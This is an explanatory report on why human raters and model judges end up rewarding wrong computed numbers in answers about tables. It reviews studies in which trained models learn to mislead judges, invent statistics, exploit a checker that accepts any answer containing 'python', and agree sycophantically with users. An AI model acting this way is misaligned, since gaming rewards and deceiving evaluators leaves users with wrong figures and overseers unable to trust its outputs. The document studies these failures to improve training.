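Suppose raters compare two answers about the sales table, one with the correct 11.7% and one with 12.8%, and over many such comparisons a share p of them prefer the correct one. If the reward model scores the correct answer higher by a gap of Δ, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that a share 1 / (1 + e^−Δ) will prefer it. Setting this share equal to p and solving for the gap gives

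Δ = ln(p / (1 − p))

If 90% of raters prefer the correct answer, the gap is ln 9, or about 2.20. If they split evenly, the gap is zero, and if most prefer the wrong answer, it is negative.

Let d be the probability that a rater notices the wrong number, and assume that a rater who notices it always prefers the correct answer. The others choose on style, such as clarity or confidence, and prefer the correct answer with probability q. Then

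p = d + (1 − d)q

| Notices the error (d) | Prefers the correct answer on style (q) | Prefers the correct answer overall (p) | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.44 | −0.24 |

In the first two rows, neither answer reads better, so missed errors reduce the correct answer's lead but don't reverse it. In the third row, the wrong answer reads better, and seven in ten of the raters who miss the error prefer it. Training then rewards the wrong number, even though a fifth of the raters noticed the error.

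The gap is zero when p = 0.5, which happens at

d = (0.5 − q) / (1 − q)

For q = 0.3, the wrong answer earns more unless raters notice the error at least 29% of the time. Even if everyone who missed it preferred the wrong answer, noticing it more than half the time would be enough. The basketball raters caught about 91% of wrong numbers, but the students with the rigged calculator were suspicious of a 15% error only 7% to 21% of the time.

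These figures are illustrative. No published study seems to have measured q for computed values, and the formula assumes that all raters are alike and never reject a correct number. Raters may also notice an error and still prefer the answer, much as the model reviewers quoted wrong numbers but barely lowered their scores. In that case, d should count only the errors that change a rater's choice.

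The average detection rate can also be above the threshold while the rate for one kind of error is below it. Suppose raters notice 90% of wrong printed values and 10% of wrong computed values, and q is 0.3 for both. The average is 50%, well above the threshold, but the gap is 2.59 for printed values and −0.53 for computed ones. Training therefore discourages wrong printed values but encourages wrong computed ones.

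The formula also treats each pair separately, whereas a reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen. A reward model that can't compute the growth rate from the table can't learn to reward the correct one, however careful the raters were, though it can still learn which style they liked.

### More raters

Projects often collect several judgements of the same pair. If three raters choose independently, and each prefers the correct answer with probability p, the majority prefers it with probability 3p² − 2p³. That raises 0.60 to 0.65 but lowers 0.44 to 0.41. Voting therefore helps only if p is above 0.5, and makes things worse if p is below that.

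Raters can do better by telling each other what they found. Suppose three raters choose the correct answer if any of them has noticed the error, and otherwise vote on style. With d = 0.2, at least one notices the error 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). With q = 0.3, the gap rises from −0.24 to 0.40.

This works only if the raters miss different errors. If all three skip the same tedious sum, the chance that anyone notices the error stays at 20%, and the vote on style strengthens the preference for the wrong answer, so the gap falls to −0.52.

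Statistical corrections don't help with errors that every rater misses. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, estimated how strict each of 15 raters was when scoring news summaries. Adjusting for this changed the ranking of the systems that wrote the summaries. But the method compares raters with one another, so a summary with a wrong number still looks accurate if nobody noticed the error. Most of the raters gave the top score for factual accuracy very often. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that this could mean either that the summaries were good or that the raters couldn't tell them apart.

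### How training amplifies the gap

A small gap in score can have a large effect, because training pushes the model towards whatever scores higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how this happens. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on raters' preferences, and sycophancy is agreeing with a user's false belief, for example by confirming a mistaken calculation.

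Developers usually maximise the reward while keeping the model close to its original behaviour. In the ideal case, this multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(βΔ), where β is the strength of the training and Δ is the first answer's reward minus the second's. Suppose a model can give only two answers and initially gives the correct one 70% of the time.

| Reward gap | Correct after weak training (β = 1) | Correct after strong training (β = 5) |
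|---|---|---|
| 2.20 | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.41 | 78% | 95% |
| −0.24 | 65% | 41% |

With strong training, a small positive gap makes the model right nearly every time, and a small negative gap makes it wrong more often than right. The effect is weaker if the model rarely makes the error initially. A model that started at 99% correct would fall only to 97% with the negative gap and strong training.

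Shapira and colleagues show that picking the highest-scoring of several answers amplifies a bias in a similar way. In their experiments, the reward model scored agreeing with a false belief above correcting it on a considerable share of prompts, and these gaps in score shifted the models' behaviour in every set-up they tried.

### Do wrong answers become more convincing?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiments on this question. The researchers trained small models on stand-ins for human approval and then had people judge the answers. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and people had three minutes to judge it. In the other, the model wrote a program, and people had ten minutes.

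Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models were hardly more often correct. People also accepted more of the wrong answers:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

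The judges spent about as long on the trained models' answers as on the earlier ones, or slightly longer, so they hadn't become lazier. In one case a model invented economic statistics, and the judge cited them as a reason for agreeing.

Wen and colleagues modeled the programming reward on how people check code. People in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward went to any program that passed the two easiest tests. After training, the model's faulty programs could pass all the tests the judges wrote. As a control, the researchers also trained models on actual correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when wrong.

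Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the story experiment (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the text. The reward models weren't given the stories, so they could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and higher reward no longer came with lower correctness.

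Wen and colleagues replied that they left the information out deliberately, because real raters can't check long documents either. That is true of some raters, but their paper doesn't mention this choice, and a model that can't see the story can't learn to answer correctly. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study. They accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that these experiments show how strong the effect normally is.

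For table questions, the dispute suggests that it matters a great deal whether the judge can see the source and uses it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes a similar point about references. Someone has to check an answer to tell whether it is sourced or only looks sourced, and checking is "the expensive step that preference pipelines skip."

Rewarding a model only for persuasion can make it invent many more claims. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded small models only for changing a listener's beliefs. In one test against a stubborn listener, invented claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six after 100 training steps.

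### Judges that don't calculate first

The clearest evidence on arithmetic comes from model judges. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model answer school mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The same model then judged the answers without a reference answer, and training rewarded the ones it accepted.

After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, but accuracy stayed at about 20%. The judge accepted 91% of the wrong answers, up from 65%, although these answers were tidy and, on average, shorter than before. When Zhou rewarded correct final answers instead, the judge's acceptance rate didn't rise like this.

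A panel of three judges from different model families gave little protection, unanimously accepting 55% of the wrong answers. They did so in 581 cases, compared with about 497 expected if their mistakes had been independent. Training the model to satisfy the whole panel raised the share of its wrong answers that the panel accepted from 41% to 73%.

Changing the order in which the judge worked helped. On a smaller set of 128 questions, a judge told to recompute the answer and reject the one given when unsure still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could see the given answer throughout. The answer being checked had apparently influenced the first judge's calculation.

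This remedy requires a judge that can solve the problem and a final answer that can be compared exactly. These judges solved 93% of the mathematics problems, but a smaller model was slightly worse at judging programs when it had to commit to its own solution first.

This effect can't be as large in accurate models, because the gap between the share of answers accepted and the share correct can't exceed the share that are wrong. When Zhou let the model reason at length, it got 84% right, and the gap was only 9 percentage points after training. Current models answer roughly 87% of questions about financial tables correctly. Models do seem to learn to exploit weaker judges faster, as *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) finds within one model family.

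### Can reward models see a wrong number in a table?

A reward model for table questions has to use the picture of the table as well as the answer. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) is about reward models that rely on shortcuts in the text alone. Such a model could score "total sales grew 12.8%" without using the table.

No published test seems to check whether multimodal reward models recognise wrong sums, shares or growth rates. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) lists the three main tests of such models, with 1,247, 4,711 and 170 examples. The largest, Multimodal RewardBench, has six categories, including correctness, reasoning and questions about images, but none is specifically about computed values.

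The nearest available evidence comes from a test of copying. In *Visual-ERM* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a model compares a chart, table or drawing with a faulty reproduction and lists the differences, including wrong numbers. On tables, GPT-5.2 scored 39.3 out of 100 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 48.1, on a measure that combines precision and recall. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 7.0 before special training and 56.4 after it. Newer models may do better, and the scores cover faults in layout as well as in numbers. Still, a judge that misses a wrong digit when it can compare both versions is unlikely to notice the resulting error in a growth rate.

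Liu and colleagues also tested a reward that measures only how similar two tables are. One reproduction scored 0.92 out of 1 despite wrong headers and numbers. Training on this score raised the reward steadily, but the model's average result on table tests fell from 76.8 to 74.8. Training with their own reward model raised the average to 79.5.

### Rewarding an answer that a program has checked

If a question has a known answer, a developer can base the reward on that answer instead of on raters' approval. A program compares the model's final number with the stored answer and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the mistakes such programs make.

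They describe a threshold for programs that check answers, much like the one for raters. Let J be the share of correct answers that the program accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the program's mistakes are random, training improves the model when J is above zero, has no effect when J is zero and makes the model worse when J is below zero. A program that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.6, so the model should learn about 60% as fast as it would with a perfect check.

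Models can learn from poor checks of this kind. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a model still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. Another model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, so the simple theory doesn't always hold.

Checker mistakes that a model can learn to trigger are much more harmful. In another experiment, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. This difference probably applies to raters too. An occasional slip mostly slows learning, but if raters never add up long columns, a model can learn that errors in those sums are not penalized.

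Checkers for numbers also make mistakes. Some reject a correct answer because it is in an unexpected format, such as 1/2 instead of 0.5. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Another audit found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more. An error of one may be harmless for sales in dollars, but it matters for a year's count of deaths.

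### V-tableR1: rewarding the cells as well as the answer

If two misreadings cancel out, a check of the final number still passes the answer. In *V-tableR1* (April 2026), Jiang, An and colleagues tried to fix this for pictures of tables. Their model has to write down the row, column and value of each cell before it calculates. A process reward model, called the critic, scores these steps between 0 and 1.

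To train the critic, the researchers had a language model corrupt cell positions and values in good solutions. The worse the damage, the lower the score the critic had to learn to give. The reward then combines format, answer and steps:

| Final answer | Critic's score for the steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | High | Format score + 1 + bonus |
| Correct | Middling | Format score + 1 + part of the bonus |
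| Correct | Low | Format score + reduced credit for the answer |
| Wrong | Any | Format score only |

If the model read North's sales as 56.7 and South's as 28.8 but still got 11.7%, a good critic would give the steps a low score, and the model would lose part of the credit. As the last row shows, good-looking steps earn nothing when the answer is wrong, so the model can't get the bonus just by writing steps that the critic scores highly. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which developers used step scores as the whole reward, and a small model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71% to 31%.

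After reinforcement learning, the version with 4 billion parameters answered an average of 55.4% of table questions correctly across five tests, up from 46.6%. On Chen and colleagues' questions about company reports, it rose from 18.9% to 29.0%. Its five-test average was slightly above that of an open model 18 times its size (54.9%) but well below that of Gemini 2.5 Flash (66.6%).

Only part of this improvement comes from the critic. The researchers tested the reward with and without it on the version with 2 billion parameters:

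| | Judging claims about tables | Answering questions about tables |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 82.2% | 43.5% |
| Reward without the critic | 83.1% | 49.3% |
| Reward with the critic | 86.1% | 51.0% |

The critic accounts for most of the gain on claims but less than a quarter of the gain on questions. A plausible reason is that a model can often guess correctly whether a claim is true but can seldom guess a number, so checking the answer alone rewards guessing more often on claims.

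GPT-5 also graded 1,000 solutions on how accurately they located cells. The trained model averaged 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.3 for the original model. The original model had not been trained on tables at all, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the critic. In one example, the original model was asked for a football player's total rushing yards and gave his receiving total, 4,911. The trained model found the right column and answered 8,189.

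### What these rewards leave out

An automatic reward needs an answer key, so someone has to compute the correct number first. V-tableR1's critic can score steps without a key, but its score changes the reward only when the final answer matches the key. Most spreadsheets that users upload have no key, and if a key contains a mistake, the model learns it.

An answer key also allows for only one reading of an ambiguous question. If the key gives North's contribution to growth as 54%, a model that answers 48%, using the other denominator, gets no credit. A program that extracts only the number will also accept "total sales grew 11.7 percentage points", where the unit should be percent.

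Longer answers are harder still to check. A request to summarise the year's sales has no single correct result, and the reply may contain ten computed values, omit the most important one, or draw a conclusion that the numbers don't support. Developers can check some of the values by program, but they still need people, or models trained on people's judgements, to assess the rest. V-tableR1 also relies on a table's rows and columns to identify where each number came from, and an infographic may not have any.
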